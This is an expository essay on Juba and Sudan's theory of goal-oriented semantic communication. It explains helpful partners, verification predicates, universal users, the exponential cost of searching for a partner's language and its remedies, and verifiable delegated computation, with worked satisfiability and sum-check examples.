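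Because G can depend on the partner's hidden states, two runs that look identical to the user may differ in whether they achieve the goal. In his slides, Sudan is less strict about a related case, in which a partner is trying to send the user an algorithm. He argues that two algorithms the user can't distinguish are equally useful to the user. That is reasonable when everything the user cares about eventually reaches it, but not when the user wants a page printed in another building. The 2009 definition covers this user too, but as a result it includes goals that no user can verify.

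### The helpful partner

A user can succeed only with a partner that is able to help, since no strategy will get a page out of a printer that ignores every message. The definition of such a partner can't assume that it already understands that particular user, so Juba and Sudan require only that it could help some user of comparable power.

Let ℬ be a class of user strategies, such as all those that run in polynomial time. Write A_γ ↔ B(x) for the exchange between a partner A that starts in state γ and a user strategy B with private input x. The partner A is (G, ℬ)-helpful if there is a B in ℬ such that, for every γ and every x, there is a round n₀ with

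Pr[G(A_γ ↔ B(x), n) = 1 for all n ≥ n₀] ≥ 1 − negl(n₀),

where negl stands for some negligible function. In words, one permitted strategy reaches the goal and stays there, whatever the input and whatever state the partner starts in.

The same B has to work for every γ. In the earlier example, a silent partner is in one of two states, and the user must name which. A program that always outputs "first" is correct for the first state, and one that always outputs "second" is correct for the second. But no single program is correct for both, so this partner is not helpful.

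The 2007 draft gives a subtler case. In each round the partner secretly tosses a coin. On heads it answers the user's question truthfully, and on tails it gives the opposite answer. Someone who knew the result of each toss could always recover the truth, but a user who doesn't know it receives only random bits. To exclude such partners, the draft requires that one strategy work after every history of earlier messages. The 2009 definition replaces "every history" with "every state", which is equivalent if every state can be reached through some history.

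This condition also makes trial and error possible. After sending a printer forty files in the wrong format, a user cannot tell what state the printer is in, but a file in the right format must still print. The condition is strong enough to exclude a printer that one bad command can jam permanently and a website that locks an account after three wrong passwords, even if either would have worked for a user that got it right the first time. Juba and Sudan acknowledge that the condition restricts the partner somewhat and defend it as a simple way of dealing with partners whose behaviour changes over time.

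The choice of ℬ also affects which partners count as helpful. If ℬ contained every algorithm, however slow, a silent partner would count as helpful for any problem that a computer can solve, because some strategy in ℬ would solve it alone. Limiting ℬ to polynomial time means that a partner doesn't count as helpful just because an impossibly slow user could do the work. ℬ still contains many strategies that our user has never come across. A printer that works only with a driver from a defunct manufacturer is helpful, since the driver is a program in ℬ, even if no copy of it survives. In his 2010 doctoral thesis, *Universal semantic communication*, Juba models a complete lack of common background by allowing the user to face any partner with which some agent of similar power could achieve the goal.

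### The verification predicate

A user that varies its behaviour needs one part that stays fixed. Juba and Sudan divide the user into an interpreter, which is one candidate way of talking to the partner, and a controller, which runs the interpreter and watches it. In the printing example, each interpreter might be one file format. The controller can observe everything that happens inside the interpreter and every message exchanged with the partner, but nothing inside the partner. Juba and Sudan write this record as hist(I(x; R) | A_γ), where I is the interpreter, x its private input and R its coin tosses.

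Let ℐ be a class of interpreters and 𝒜 a class of partners. A function V from histories to {0, 1} is a (G, ℐ, 𝒜)-verification predicate if, for every A in 𝒜, every I in ℐ and every input x,

whenever V(hist(I(x; R) | A_γ)) = 1, also G(A_γ ↔ I(x; R), n) = 1,

with probability 1 − negl(|x|) over R. Here n is the final round and |x| is the length of the input.

One can read the probability in this definition in two ways, and only one of them works. Suppose a partner defends a false sum in the sum-check protocol and escapes detection once in a trillion attempts. If we consider only the runs in which the user accepts, every one of them is a failure, so the chance of error given acceptance is 1. The protocol is nevertheless as safe as anybody could wish, because the user will almost certainly never accept. What has to be negligible is the probability that V accepts and the goal fails in the same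 run:

Pr[V = 1 and G = 0] ≤ negl(|x|).

Goldreich and colleagues state the condition in this form when they redefine it for tasks where the user stops after reaching the goal once. Juba and Sudan's own proofs also use it this way.

V is stricter than G in that V = 1 implies G = 1, apart from negligible error, while G = 1 need not imply V = 1. Juba and Sudan point out that the two functions also depend on different information. Both can depend on the messages, the private input and the private output. G can also depend on the partner's rule and states, but not on the user's inner workings, whereas V can depend on all the inner workings of the interpreter but not on those of the partner.

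V can't depend on the partner's states because the user has no access to them, but it needs the interpreter's inner workings because the messages alone may prove very little. In the sum-check protocol, the user draws each random number after the partner has committed to a polynomial. A partner that knew the numbers beforehand could choose false polynomials to fit them, and the messages would look the same. The history shows when the interpreter drew its random numbers, so V can distinguish a real test from one in which the partner knew them in advance.

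V also depends on the classes ℐ and 𝒜. A test may be sound for all the printers in one office but unsound for printers in general.

### The verifiable goal

A sound verification predicate can still be useless if it takes too long to compute. Suppose the user wants to know whether a formula is satisfiable. The formula is the user's private input and the verdict is its private output, so the history contains both. A predicate that tried every assignment and accepted exactly when the verdict was right would agree with G on every history, but a user that could compute it would not need a partner.

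The report therefore defines a verifiable goal, which it calls a "syntactic goal", as a pair (V, ℐ) that meets these conditions:

- The user can efficiently enumerate the class ℐ.
- V is a (G, ℐ, 𝒜)-verification predicate.
- A strategy in ℬ can compute V while it runs the interpreters in turn.

To "efficiently enumerate" the interpreters in ℐ, one master program must work through them so that, for each I in ℐ, some strategy in the permitted class follows the master program until it reaches I, and then runs I. The failed attempts before I must not take so much time that the whole run leaves the class. A method that Leonid Levin published in 1973 makes this possible for polynomial time.

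V indicates to the controller only whether an interpreter has succeeded. It does not indicate what to say next or how close a failed attempt came. The controller takes the next thing to try from the enumeration.

We can now ask which partners are useful to a user that relies on V. A partner A is (V, ℐ)-helpful if there is an interpreter I in ℐ such that, for every state γ and every input x,

Pr[V(hist(I(x) | A_γ)) = 1] ≥ 1 − negl(n).

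This is the earlier definition of helpfulness with V in place of G and ℐ in place of ℬ. The partner now has to enable some interpreter to produce a history that passes the test, which may be harder than enabling it to reach the goal.

Soundness alone ensures that any partner in 𝒜 that can help satisfy V can also help with G. Suppose that with partner A some interpreter makes V accept with probability 1 − ε, and that V accepts a failure with probability at most δ. Then the interpreter reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε − δ. If ε and δ are negligible, so is their sum. A strategy in ℬ can run this interpreter, so A is (G, ℬ)-helpful.

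The converse is an extra requirement. Juba and Sudan call a verifiable goal well designed if

for every A in 𝒜, (G, ℬ)-helpful implies (V, ℐ)-helpful.

When a verifiable goal is well designed, a user can insist on the test without ruling out any partner that could have helped. Otherwise, the user may keep trying interpreters forever with such a partner, rejecting each success because the evidence is missing. The theorems of 2009 establish when a well-designed verifiable goal exists.

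When (V, ℐ) is well designed, the same partners are helpful by either measure, even though V and G may accept different histories. V may reject many runs in which the user achieved its goal, as long as every helpful partner also allows some run that V accepts. Juba's 2013 survey, *Compatibility among Diversity*, gives the example of a user that directs robots in a warehouse. A robot puts a package in the right place, but a stack of goods blocks the sensor's view, so the test does not detect that the goal has been achieved. Juba considers this acceptable provided that the user can do something further to get a positive signal, such as having the obstruction moved or arranging for another robot to report the delivery.

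### A worked example: satisfiability

Suppose a partner can tell whether any logical formula is satisfiable, but answers only "satisfiable" or "not". V accepts when the interpreter outputs "satisfiable" together with an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true. The partner never sends an assignment, so V may seem to require something this partner can't provide.

Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

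The interpreter can find the assignment with four questions by fixing one variable at a time, as a user does when checking a program for SAT.

| Values fixed so far | What remains of the formula | Partner's answer | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | the whole formula | satisfiable | looks for an assignment |
| a = true | c and (not b or not c) | satisfiable | keeps a = true |
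| a = true, b = true | c and not c | not | changes b to false |
| a = true, b = false, c = true | nothing, since every clause is true | satisfiable | keeps c = true |

The interpreter outputs a = true, b = false, c = true. V then checks each clause. The first is true because a is true, the second because c is true, and the third because b is false, so V accepts without relying on the partner's answers. If a partner answered "satisfiable" to every question, the interpreter would set all three variables to true. That would make the third clause false, and V would reject the assignment.

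V deals with misunderstanding in the same way. Suppose the partner answers 0 for "satisfiable" and 1 for "not", but the interpreter reads them the other way round. It takes the first reply to mean that no satisfying assignment exists. If it continues anyway, the reply for a = true is 0, so it sets a to false. The reply for b = true is also 0, because c = false would complete a satisfying assignment, so the interpreter sets b to false. This makes the first clause false, so nothing can satisfy the formula and the partner replies 1 to the last question. The interpreter reads this as success and outputs a = false, b = false, c = true. V finds that the first clause is false and rejects. When the controller tries the interpreter that reads 0 as "satisfiable", it gets the correct assignment.

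The example shows why the definition of a helpful partner covers every input and every state. The user may care about only one formula, but it has to ask about several smaller ones to build its evidence. The partner must be able to help with those too, whatever questions came before. The interpreter assembles the evidence from the partner's answers, so the partner need not know what evidence is.

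The same example shows how V can be sound but badly designed. Adding the clauses (not a or b) and (a or c) makes the formula unsatisfiable. Whether a is true or false, the clauses force b and c to be true, so (not b or not c) fails. The partner correctly answers "not", and the user passes this on as its verdict. If the goal is to decide satisfiability, the user has achieved it. But V rejects because no satisfying assignment exists, and it would reject with any other interpreter and any other partner.

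To be (V, ℐ)-helpful, a partner must get V to accept on every input. No partner can do this on an unsatisfiable formula, so no partner is (V, ℐ)-helpful, even one that answers every question about satisfiability correctly and is therefore as helpful as possible with the full decision goal. V is sound, since it never accepts a wrong verdict, but it is far from well designed for this goal.

The same V is well designed for a different goal, in which the user receives only satisfiable formulas and wants a satisfying assignment. V then checks exactly what the user wants, so every partner that can help with the goal can help satisfy V. This includes the partner that answers only "satisfiable" or "not", which can help through the method in the table.

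To repair V for the full decision goal, we might let it also accept a sum-check proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. The repaired V would be sound, and with a partner that can count satisfying assignments, it would accept correct verdicts of both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable". It might still fail with the original partner, which can only decide whether a satisfying assignment exists.

### Extreme predicates

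A predicate that always outputs 0 satisfies the definition of a verification predicate for every goal, because it never accepts a failure. No partner counts as helpful under this predicate, so it is well designed only in the degenerate case where no partner in 𝒜 could help with the goal.

A predicate that always outputs 1 excludes no partner, since every partner satisfies it without doing anything, so it satisfies the implication in the definition of "well designed". But the predicate is usually unsound and so does not give a verifiable goal. Juba uses the tests that always accept and always refuse to explain why a test needs two properties, which he later calls safety and viability. The test that always accepts is viable but unsafe, and the test that always refuses is safe but unviable.

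Always accepting is sound in some situations. Let 𝒜 contain a single model of printer and ℐ a single interpreter, the correct driver for that model, and suppose the driver never fails. Every run then ends with the page in the tray, so a predicate that accepts every run makes no mistakes. Most of us print this way, letting the computer report that the job is done before we have looked at the page. The user needs a real test when it does not know which partner it has, or when partners sometimes fail.

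Juba and Sudan mention a user that wants to learn new theorems from a partner that may be unable or unwilling to prove what it asserts. Suppose the theorems are too deep for the user to find alone, and the predicate V accepts a statement only if it comes with a proof. V is sound because the user can check a proof line by line. If the goal is just to end up with a true and deep statement, a partner that has a list of true statements, say from a book whose proofs are lost, can help with the goal, but it may be no help in satisfying V.

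The interpreter can still get a proof from a partner that never writes proofs, if the partner can say whether any given mathematical statement is true. The interpreter asks whether the theorem has a proof of at most 10,000 bits, and then whether there is such a proof that begins with 0. Continuing bit by bit, it can reconstruct a whole proof with about 10,000 questions, just as it found the values of a, b and c. This works for any theorem with a reasonably short proof. V does rule out a partner with patchy knowledge, one that knows the theorem is true but can't answer the questions that lead to a proof.

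The user could keep this partner by no longer demanding proofs, but that would be sound only if the user could rule out in advance any partner that sends false statements of the same kind.

Changing the goal can also make V well designed, without changing V or the partners. In their formal version of this example, Juba and Sudan define the goal as obtaining a deep theorem together with its proof. The partner with the list of bare truths then no longer counts as helpful with the goal, so V does not lose it in the sense of the definition. A user that wanted proofs misses nothing, but one that only wanted to know what is true gets no more from that partner than before.

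## When a verifiable goal exists, and whom it must withstand: the theorems of 2009

A user can write a sound test for satisfiability by hand, but it is not obvious which other goals have such a test. Juba and Sudan answered this by linking it to whether a single user strategy can succeed with every partner in a class.

They call such a strategy universal. With every partner in the class 𝒜, from every starting state and on every input x, it must stop after some number of rounds, and the goal must then hold except with negligible probability. It must also be efficient, meaning that for each partner, some strategy in the permitted class ℬ behaves just as the universal strategy does with that partner. If ℬ contains the polynomial-time strategies, the universal strategy takes polynomial time with each partner, but the polynomial may be far larger for one partner than for another. A computer with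 a universal strategy for printing could use any printer in 𝒜 without a driver.

### Why a universal strategy and a test come together

Let the interpreters be the permitted strategies themselves, so that ℐ = ℬ. Juba and Sudan's equivalence theorem then reads:

A universal strategy for G and 𝒜 exists if and only if there is a verifiable goal (V, ℬ) such that every partner in 𝒜 is (V, ℬ)-helpful.

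The theorem covers polynomial time and any other class that shares a few of its properties. For instance, the user must be able to list the members of the class efficiently, and cutting a member short must produce another member of the class.

Suppose first that B is a universal strategy. B's choice to stop depends only on its history, and B almost never stops with the goal unmet, so it already contains a test of success. To extract the test, let V run B alongside the interpreter, with the same input, coin tosses and replies from the partner. V accepts if the interpreter sends exactly what B would have sent, up to the point where B stops.

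Whenever V accepts, B would have stopped too, so V is sound for 𝒜. The user can also get V to accept with every partner A in 𝒜, because some permitted strategy behaves just as B does with A. Run as an interpreter, that strategy will almost always reach B's stopping point, where V accepts.

Now suppose instead that the user has V. It can try interpreters until V accepts one, but it must avoid getting stuck on one that never finishes. Levin's method therefore limits the time each interpreter gets. In phase t, the user runs each interpreter with a description of ℓ ≤ t bits for 2^(t−ℓ) steps, and applies V to the runs that finish. If no description is the beginning of another, phase t takes at most 2^t steps. An interpreter that has an ℓ-bit description and needs T steps gets enough time by phase ℓ + log₂ T, rounded up. The search through that phase takes fewer than 4 · 2^ℓ · T steps, not counting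 the checks. For a 20-bit description and 1,000 steps, that bound is about four billion.

Failed attempts don't prevent later success, because a helpful partner must be able to help from any state. For a given partner, ℓ is fixed, so 2^ℓ is a constant and the search takes polynomial time if T is polynomial. The user therefore makes polynomially many checks, and the chance that V wrongly accepts in any of them remains negligible.

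Although V only checks whether B would have stopped, extracting it from B shows that a user needs a test to stop reliably, however cleverly the user communicates. Juba puts this in terms of design, saying that an engineer loses nothing by building every such user from a test and a separate search.

The theorem can also show that a universal strategy is impossible. In a single toss from the earlier coin example, suppose one partner passes on the result and another reverses it. Each is helpful, since the user can succeed with the first by repeating the message and with the second by reversing it, but the user cannot tell the partners apart. There is therefore no sound test that both can help satisfy, and no strategy is universal for the pair.

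These results apply to a user that has to stop. Goldreich and colleagues found that a user that runs forever, and is allowed a finite number of failures, can sometimes succeed without any test.

When 𝒜 is the class of all helpful partners, a universal strategy for 𝒜 implies that a well-designed verifiable goal exists. The theorem gives a V that every helpful partner can help satisfy, which is what "well designed" means. Conversely, if a well-designed verifiable goal exists, the search through interpreters succeeds with every helpful partner, so any partner that can help some user of comparable power can help this user too.

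### Which partners come with a helpful one

So far, V only has to be sound for partners in 𝒜. Juba and Sudan proved that, under one condition on the class of partners and one on the goal, a user needs as strong a test as it would need against liars, even if every partner in 𝒜 is helpful.

The class must be semantically closed. Take a partner A from the class, a reversible translation f that turns each message into another message, and any simple partner A′. From these we can build a new partner that handles an incoming message β as follows:

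- If β is a translation of some message, the new partner translates it back, gets A's answer, and sends the translation of that answer.
- If β is not a translation of anything, the new partner replies as A′ would.

The two parts keep separate states, so no message to one affects the other. A class is semantically closed if it contains every partner we can build from its members in this way. The translation, its reverse and A′ must run in logarithmic memory, which is enough for a few counters and pointers into the message.

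For example, suppose A answers questions about satisfiability, f puts the word "please" before every message, and A′ replies "not" to everything. The new partner correctly answers questions that begin with "please" and replies "not" to all other messages. A semantically closed class that contains A must also contain this partner. A class that contains only one model of printer is not semantically closed, because it lacks the translated versions.

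The class of all helpful partners is semantically closed. If a strategy succeeds with A, a user can succeed with the new partner by translating everything it sends and receives. (This assumes that the goal doesn't depend on the exact wording of the messages, which translation changes.)

The goal must be simulation closed, which means that if it holds with a partner that imitates another, sending the same messages by different inner workings, it must also hold with the partner being imitated. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is simulation closed because success depends only on the user's input and answer. Deciding whether the partner is a fast machine is not, because a slow machine can imitate a fast one by sending the same messages. If the user then answers "slow", the answer is right for the slow imitator but wrong for the fast original.

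### A test that is sound for helpful partners is sound for all

In their theorem on verifiability, Juba and Sudan prove that if G is simulation closed, and 𝒜 is semantically closed and nonempty, then every verification predicate that is sound for 𝒜 is sound for all partners, including those that help nobody and those that try to deceive.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some partner D outside 𝒜 fools V. Then for some interpreter I and input x, V accepts failed runs with more than negligible probability. Take a finite set of these runs whose total probability is still more than negligible, and let ℓ be the length of the longest message that I sends in any of them.

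Any partner A in 𝒜 can be used to build a two-faced partner. When a message begins with ℓ + 1 zeros, the two-faced partner removes them, lets A answer the rest, and puts the zeros in front of the answer. It replies to any other message as D did in the failed runs. Adding zeros is an easily reversible translation. D may have needed enormous computing power to work out its replies, but there are only finitely many, so a simple machine can store them in a table. The two-faced partner is therefore built from A in the permitted way, so 𝒜 contains it.

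In the failed runs, I never sends a message long enough to reach the helpful part. It receives the same replies that D gave, so the history is the same and V accepts again. The goal is still unmet, because the two-faced partner imitates D and G is simulation closed. V is therefore unsound for a partner in 𝒜, which contradicts the assumption. The proof builds a different partner for each problematic input x, so "negligible" must mean a single bound that covers all the partners in the class.

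Suppose a user wants to know whether a formula is satisfiable and reasons that a helpful partner must know the answer. The user worries only about being misunderstood, so its V accepts a verdict once the partner has given it for ten reworded copies of the formula, each at most 1,000 bits long. A partner could answer "unsatisfiable" to every message that short, but answer correctly whenever a message starts with 1,001 zeros. V would then accept "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula. This partner is helpful, because a user that always added the zeros would always get the right answer. V is sound only if it requires evidence that no partner could fake, such as an interactive proof.

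Nobody in this example has to be malicious, since the ten messages might all happen to mean "please say no" in the partner's language. For any finite pattern of replies that a liar could produce, a semantically closed class contains a partner that gives the same replies through an innocent misunderstanding. A good reputation doesn't help unless the user knows how the satisfied customers talked to the partner. If the partner has served a thousand other customers well, they may all have known to add the zeros, so the user can't infer from their success how the partner will reply to its own messages.

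If G is simulation closed, at least one helpful partner exists, and a universal strategy exists for all helpful partners, then there is a well-designed verifiable goal whose test is sound against every partner. A user that relies on this test may search forever with an unhelpful partner, but it will almost never accept a failure. Juba notes that designers who only want their devices to be compatible therefore need tools from cryptography. Goldreich and colleagues later proved a counterpart of the theorem for endless runs.

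### What a user must know to get by with less

A weaker check is enough only if the user rules out the two-faced partners, and then the class of partners it allows for is no longer semantically closed. Giving up simulation closure instead does not help, because a goal that is not simulation closed depends on something about the partner that another machine could imitate, which makes the goal harder to verify. Juba and Sudan give an example in which neither closure condition holds, a test of a partner's computing ability. They attribute the user's success to the lack of semantic closure and some of the difficulty to the lack of simulation closure.

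The user whose driver never fails with the only printer it will meet is in the easiest position, because it can safely accept every run. It relies on an assumption about how this printer responds to the messages this user sends, whereas "the printer is helpful to somebody" is about how the printer responds to messages the user may never think of. Useful knowledge can be much less complete than a driver. For instance, a user might know that its partner ignores any padding in front of a question. That would rule out the partner that answers correctly only after 1,001 zeros, but not every other partner that could fool the ten-copy test.

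Juba and Sudan mention common knowledge between the parties as one way to narrow the class. The weaker check can then be relied on only if the assumption used to narrow the class is true.

### The price of assuming nothing

The search through interpreters takes time proportional to 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the interpreter that works. Juba and Sudan proved that a user can't, in general, avoid this search by learning the partner's language from its replies.

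Their proof uses partners that each require a secret prefix, a string of k bits. A partner helps normally when a message begins with its prefix and replies with an empty message otherwise. Every such partner is helpful, because a user that knows the prefix only has to add it to each message. This makes the user's program about k bits longer and only slightly slower. If a semantically closed class contains the ordinary partner, which needs no prefix, it also contains all 2^k of these partners.

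Silence after a wrong guess excludes only that one string, so a user that doesn't know the prefix may need up to 2^k trials, and about half that on average. At a thousand trials a second, trying every 20-bit prefix takes about 17 minutes, and trying every 40-bit prefix takes about 35 years.

The full theorem must also cover a user that reaches the goal without finding the prefix. It therefore requires the goal to be nontrivial, meaning that with a silent partner, every permitted strategy fails on infinitely many inputs with probability at least 2/3. Suppose the goal is also simulation closed, and the number of rounds a universal user needs is some power of the input length n, say n², times a factor that grows more slowly than exponentially in k. Let k be 4 log₂ n, so that there are n⁴ prefixes. For large n, the user finishes within about n³ rounds and tries at most one prefix in each. For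 n = 1,000, that is at most a billion of the trillion prefixes. Most of these partners therefore stay silent throughout, yet the user must still achieve the goal and stop. It could then do the same with a partner that is always silent, so the goal would be trivial.

Solving the hardest problems in PSPACE is a nontrivial goal only if the user cannot solve them alone. Complexity theorists believe that the user cannot, but they have not proved it. If they are right, no universal user can avoid the exponential overhead. Limiting the computing power of the users that a partner is meant to serve does not help, because adding a prefix takes almost no computing power.

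Goldreich and colleagues say they don't recommend implementing their universal strategies, which they offer as proof of what is possible. Two parties can do without a common language if the goal is verifiable, but having one makes communication more efficient over the long term. Juba and Sudan suggest that this may explain why we have languages at all.

### Lowering the price with shared expectations

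A designer may use a secret prefix to keep strangers out, and then wants the search for it to be long. But Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, point out that some prefixes are only conventions. For example, a file sent to a PostScript printer should begin with "%!PS-Adobe". Those ten characters are 80 bits, so a blind search could need about 10²⁴ trials, while a user with some idea of how people label files might try the string early.

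To make this precise, they describe each side's expectations by a probability distribution over user strategies. The partner's distribution, Q, says which users its designer had in mind, and t is the average time in which such a user reaches its goal. The user's distribution, P, says which strategies it thinks a typical partner would serve. The agreement between them is

α = Σ min{P(ω), Q(ω)},

where the sum runs over all strategies ω. Suppose a computer gives probability 0.5 to PostScript, 0.3 to PDF and 0.2 to plain text. The printer's designer had in mind 0.1 for PostScript, 0.2 for plain text and 0.7 for a format of the company's own. The agreement is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

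The user draws strategies at random from P, runs each for a limited time, and checks the result. Since t is an average over Q, strategies that take longer than 2t/α can make up at most α/2 of Q. The strategies that are fast enough therefore have probability at least α − α/2 = α/2 under P. The user needs about 2/α draws to find one of them and spends up to 2t/α steps on each, or 4t/α² in all. With α = 0.3, that is about 44 times as many steps as a typical intended user would need. The actual bound is somewhat larger because the user knows neither α nor t in advance and must also spend time checking results. Even so, the running time no longer grows exponentially with the length of the prefix.

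The user in this scheme still verifies every answer by an interactive proof. If its expectations about the partner are wrong, it takes longer but is no more likely to accept a false answer. Using a guess about the partner this way is much safer than using it to choose a weaker test. A user unsure which of two conventions to expect can give half its probability to each. At worst this halves the agreement and makes the search about four times as long.

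The user needs good expectations, but the scheme doesn't supply them. Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, considered classes of partners with no common idea of a natural user. Suppose that for every distribution the user might draw from, the class contains a partner with which a single draw makes progress with probability at most ε. Using a theorem on two-player games, they showed that some partner in the class then requires at least 1/(3ε) attempts for an even chance of progress. If ε is one in a million, that is more than 300,000 attempts. Juba (2011), in *Conditions for efficiency in finite executions*, likewise concludes that no efficient universal strategy exists for such a class.

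The partner's design also matters. Juba and Sudan compare a well-designed partner to a laptop's USB system, which identifies a device from a long list and then follows the matching instructions. They proved that a partner can serve exponentially many kinds of user efficiently if each user begins by identifying its language. But in 2013 Juba wrote that nobody knew how to design partners that work well for natural families of users with nontrivial goals.

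### Lowering the price with simple strategies

The other main remedy assumes that a very simple interpreter will work. Juba and Vempala study an endless series of short sessions. In each, the user receives a message, sends a reply, and immediately gets a signal of success or failure. The user may fail in some sessions but aims to keep the number of failures small.

This is the standard problem of online learning, in which a learner predicts the values of an unknown function and finds out after each prediction only whether it was right. Juba and Vempala proved that the two problems are equivalent. A learner that makes at most m mistakes on a class of functions gives a user that fails in at most m + 1 sessions whenever some function in the class would work with the partner. The extra failure is one the signal may miss. Conversely, a universal user that fails at most m times is a learner that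 makes at most m mistakes.

Suppose the user receives numbers from 1 to 1,000 and must reply "yes" whenever the number reaches an unknown threshold. If it tries the thresholds one at a time, it may fail 999 times. It can instead give the reply that most of the remaining thresholds require. Each failure then eliminates at least half of them, so it fails at most nine times.

Juba and Vempala extend this to messages that are lists of n numbers, where the correct reply depends on whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold. With ten numbers and eight-bit weights, there are about 10³³ combinations of weights and threshold, but the number of failures grows only in proportion to n²(b + log n), where b is the number of bits per weight.

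The method works because there are only two possible replies, so a failure reveals the right one, whereas with many possible replies it would exclude only one. Suppose each message is a list of 20 bits, not all zero, and the user must reply with another 20 bits, each the parity of some fixed subset of the incoming bits. With only a success-or-failure signal, any user fails more than 500,000 times in the worst case. If the signal also identifies one incorrect bit after each failure, a user can limit its failures to 400. Such feedback may be available in practice, but even when only two replies are possible, most natural classes of functions have no efficient learner under standard cryptographic assumptions.

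Juba combines a narrower class of partners with a shorter search to handle a change in a network's packet format, such as the internet's move from IPv4 to IPv6. A device that nobody updates would have to find the new format by itself. The internet protocol does not confirm that a packet has arrived or that the receiver has decoded it correctly, so by the equivalence theorem no reliable strategy can use it alone. To confirm delivery, Juba uses acknowledgements like those in TCP, a protocol that runs on top of it. To check the decoding, the two ends attach to each message a short tag computed by a randomly chosen rule that they share.

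The tag is sound only against some networks. Juba assumes that the network encodes packets in a single pass with limited memory, and that a short program, or patch, converts the old format to the new. Under these assumptions, a wrongly decoded message has a correct tag with only exponentially small probability. A long enough patch could contain the shared rule and produce wrong messages with correct tags. The limit on length also shortens the search, because the device has to find only a short patch rather than a whole new program, and a short patch has little room for a secret prefix.

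It is less clear how well these remedies work in practice. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022), an engineering survey, describes the theory as the foundation of modern goal-oriented communication, but finds that it can guide the design of only simple systems, such as a server and a printer. In 2013 Juba thought it was too early to expect acceptable performance. He proposed that a user might instead learn a model of its partner's behavior and use that model to plan. His list of *Papers* includes a long series, from 2017 to 2026, on learning such models of actions for planning.

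In *Algorithms for Emergent Communication*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a related problem in which both parties learn. A sender encodes a sequence of states and a receiver decodes them. They ask which learning algorithms provably lead the two to a shared language. In Juba and Sudan's setting, the partner need not adapt to the user, so the user may have to do all the searching.

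## Which goals can be verified: computing, printing, searching, learning and testing

To reach a goal with every partner that could help, a user needs a sound test that every such partner can help the user pass. Juba and Sudan looked for such tests for a range of goals, from printing a page to telling whether the partner is human.

Goals can be classified by what success depends on. A goal is intellectual if success depends on the user's private output, such as an answer, and purely intellectual if it depends only on the user's private input and output. A goal is physical if success depends on the partner's states or on the messages the user receives, and purely physical if the user's private output makes no difference. Computing f(x) is purely intellectual, and printing is purely physical. Telling a human from a computer is both intellectual and physical, because the user's answer has to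 match a fact about its partner.

Every purely intellectual goal is simulation closed, because its definition does not refer to the partner. If the class of partners is also semantically closed, a sound test for such a goal must remain sound even when the partner lies.

### Computing an answer

Suppose the user wants the answer to a yes-or-no problem Π on its input x. Then G = 1 when the user's last private output is the right answer, Π(x). For some problems, such as whether a given program will ever stop running, no amount of memory is enough to compute the answer in every case. A partner might still know the answers and be willing to share them. Juba and Sudan proved that if Π is outside PSPACE, no user strategy works with every partner in a semantically closed class, even if all of them can help with Π.

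Their proof assumes that a universal strategy exists. The equivalence theorem then gives a test V, which must be sound against all partners. For any input x, some partner can get the user to accept the right answer with probability close to 1, and no partner can get it to accept the wrong one with more than negligible probability. As with interactive proofs, a computer with polynomial memory could work out which answer a partner can get the user to accept, so Π would be in PSPACE after all.

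A user that shared a language with an honest partner could ask and believe the reply, even for a problem outside PSPACE. *Semantic Communication* (2009), a set of lecture slides, therefore attributes the PSPACE limit to misunderstanding alone.

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, but they are the easiest to deal with. A problem in PSPACE is PSPACE-complete if every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. Deciding who wins a game of n moves is a typical example. For these problems, Juba and Sudan build V from Shamir's interactive proof. The interpreter writes the prover's messages on its private output channel and tosses fresh coins after each one. V accepts the final answer if Shamir's verifier, given those messages and coins, would have accepted a proof of it.

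V is sound because the interpreter tosses each coin only after committing to the previous message. The partner can influence what the interpreter writes but not the coins, so a wrong answer passes only as often as a false claim would get past Shamir's verifier, which happens with negligible probability.

V is also well designed, because a partner that can decide a PSPACE-complete problem can also supply Shamir's proofs, even if it only answers yes or no. Each bit of the honest prover's next message is the answer to a yes-or-no question in PSPACE, which the interpreter translates into an instance of Π and asks the partner. In the small sum-check example, the honest prover's first message was 3X + 2, modulo 101. Each of the two coefficients takes seven bits, so the interpreter could obtain the message with 14 questions, such as "Is the last bit of the coefficient of X a 1?" For the formula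 with 40 variables and 170 clauses, a complete proof would take about 840,000 questions. A partner that can decide who wins games could answer all of them once the interpreter had translated them into games.

### Delegating work to a faster machine

Nobody has a partner that can solve PSPACE-complete problems in a reasonable time, so Juba and Sudan scaled the construction down to a partner that works in polynomial time and a weaker user. They imagine a handheld device that needs to solve a linear program, that is, to find the best values for many quantities subject to limits such as budgets and capacities. The device requests help from an unfamiliar server within range. The device has polynomial time but only logarithmic memory, so it can keep track of its place in the data but cannot store a copy.

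*On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* notes that the original interactive proofs have limited practical use because the server, which acts as the prover, must follow a very complex strategy. In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) devised a proof in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time. Earlier methods turned the whole computation into a single algebraic expression. Their method treats the computation as a layered circuit, in which each gate combines two values from the layer below, and checks one layer at a time.

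Suppose a circuit multiplies 2 by 3 and 4 by 5, then adds the products. The correct output is 6 + 20 = 26, but the partner claims 27. The user asks for the line whose values at 0 and 1 are the two products. The true line is 6 + 14X, but its two values add up to 26, so the partner has to send a different line whose values add up to 27, such as 6 + 15X. Working modulo 101, the user draws a random number, say 10. The partner's line gives 55 there, and the true line gives 45.

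In a circuit this small, the user can work out the 45 from the inputs and reject the claim. In a large circuit, that would take too much computation, so the user runs the sum-check protocol, which turns the claim about one point in this layer into a claim about one point in the layer below. The user repeats this down to the input, where it can do the calculation itself. It needs little memory because it only has to remember the current claim.

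The user must also know how the gates are connected, but it doesn't have time to read the whole circuit. Some circuits are regular enough for the user to work out any connection from a short description. For others, the user asks the partner about the connections and requires a proof of those answers too. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a user with logarithmic memory can check every problem in P this way, even if all its coin tosses are public. The checking time depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of layers, so the savings are greatest for computations that need few layers.

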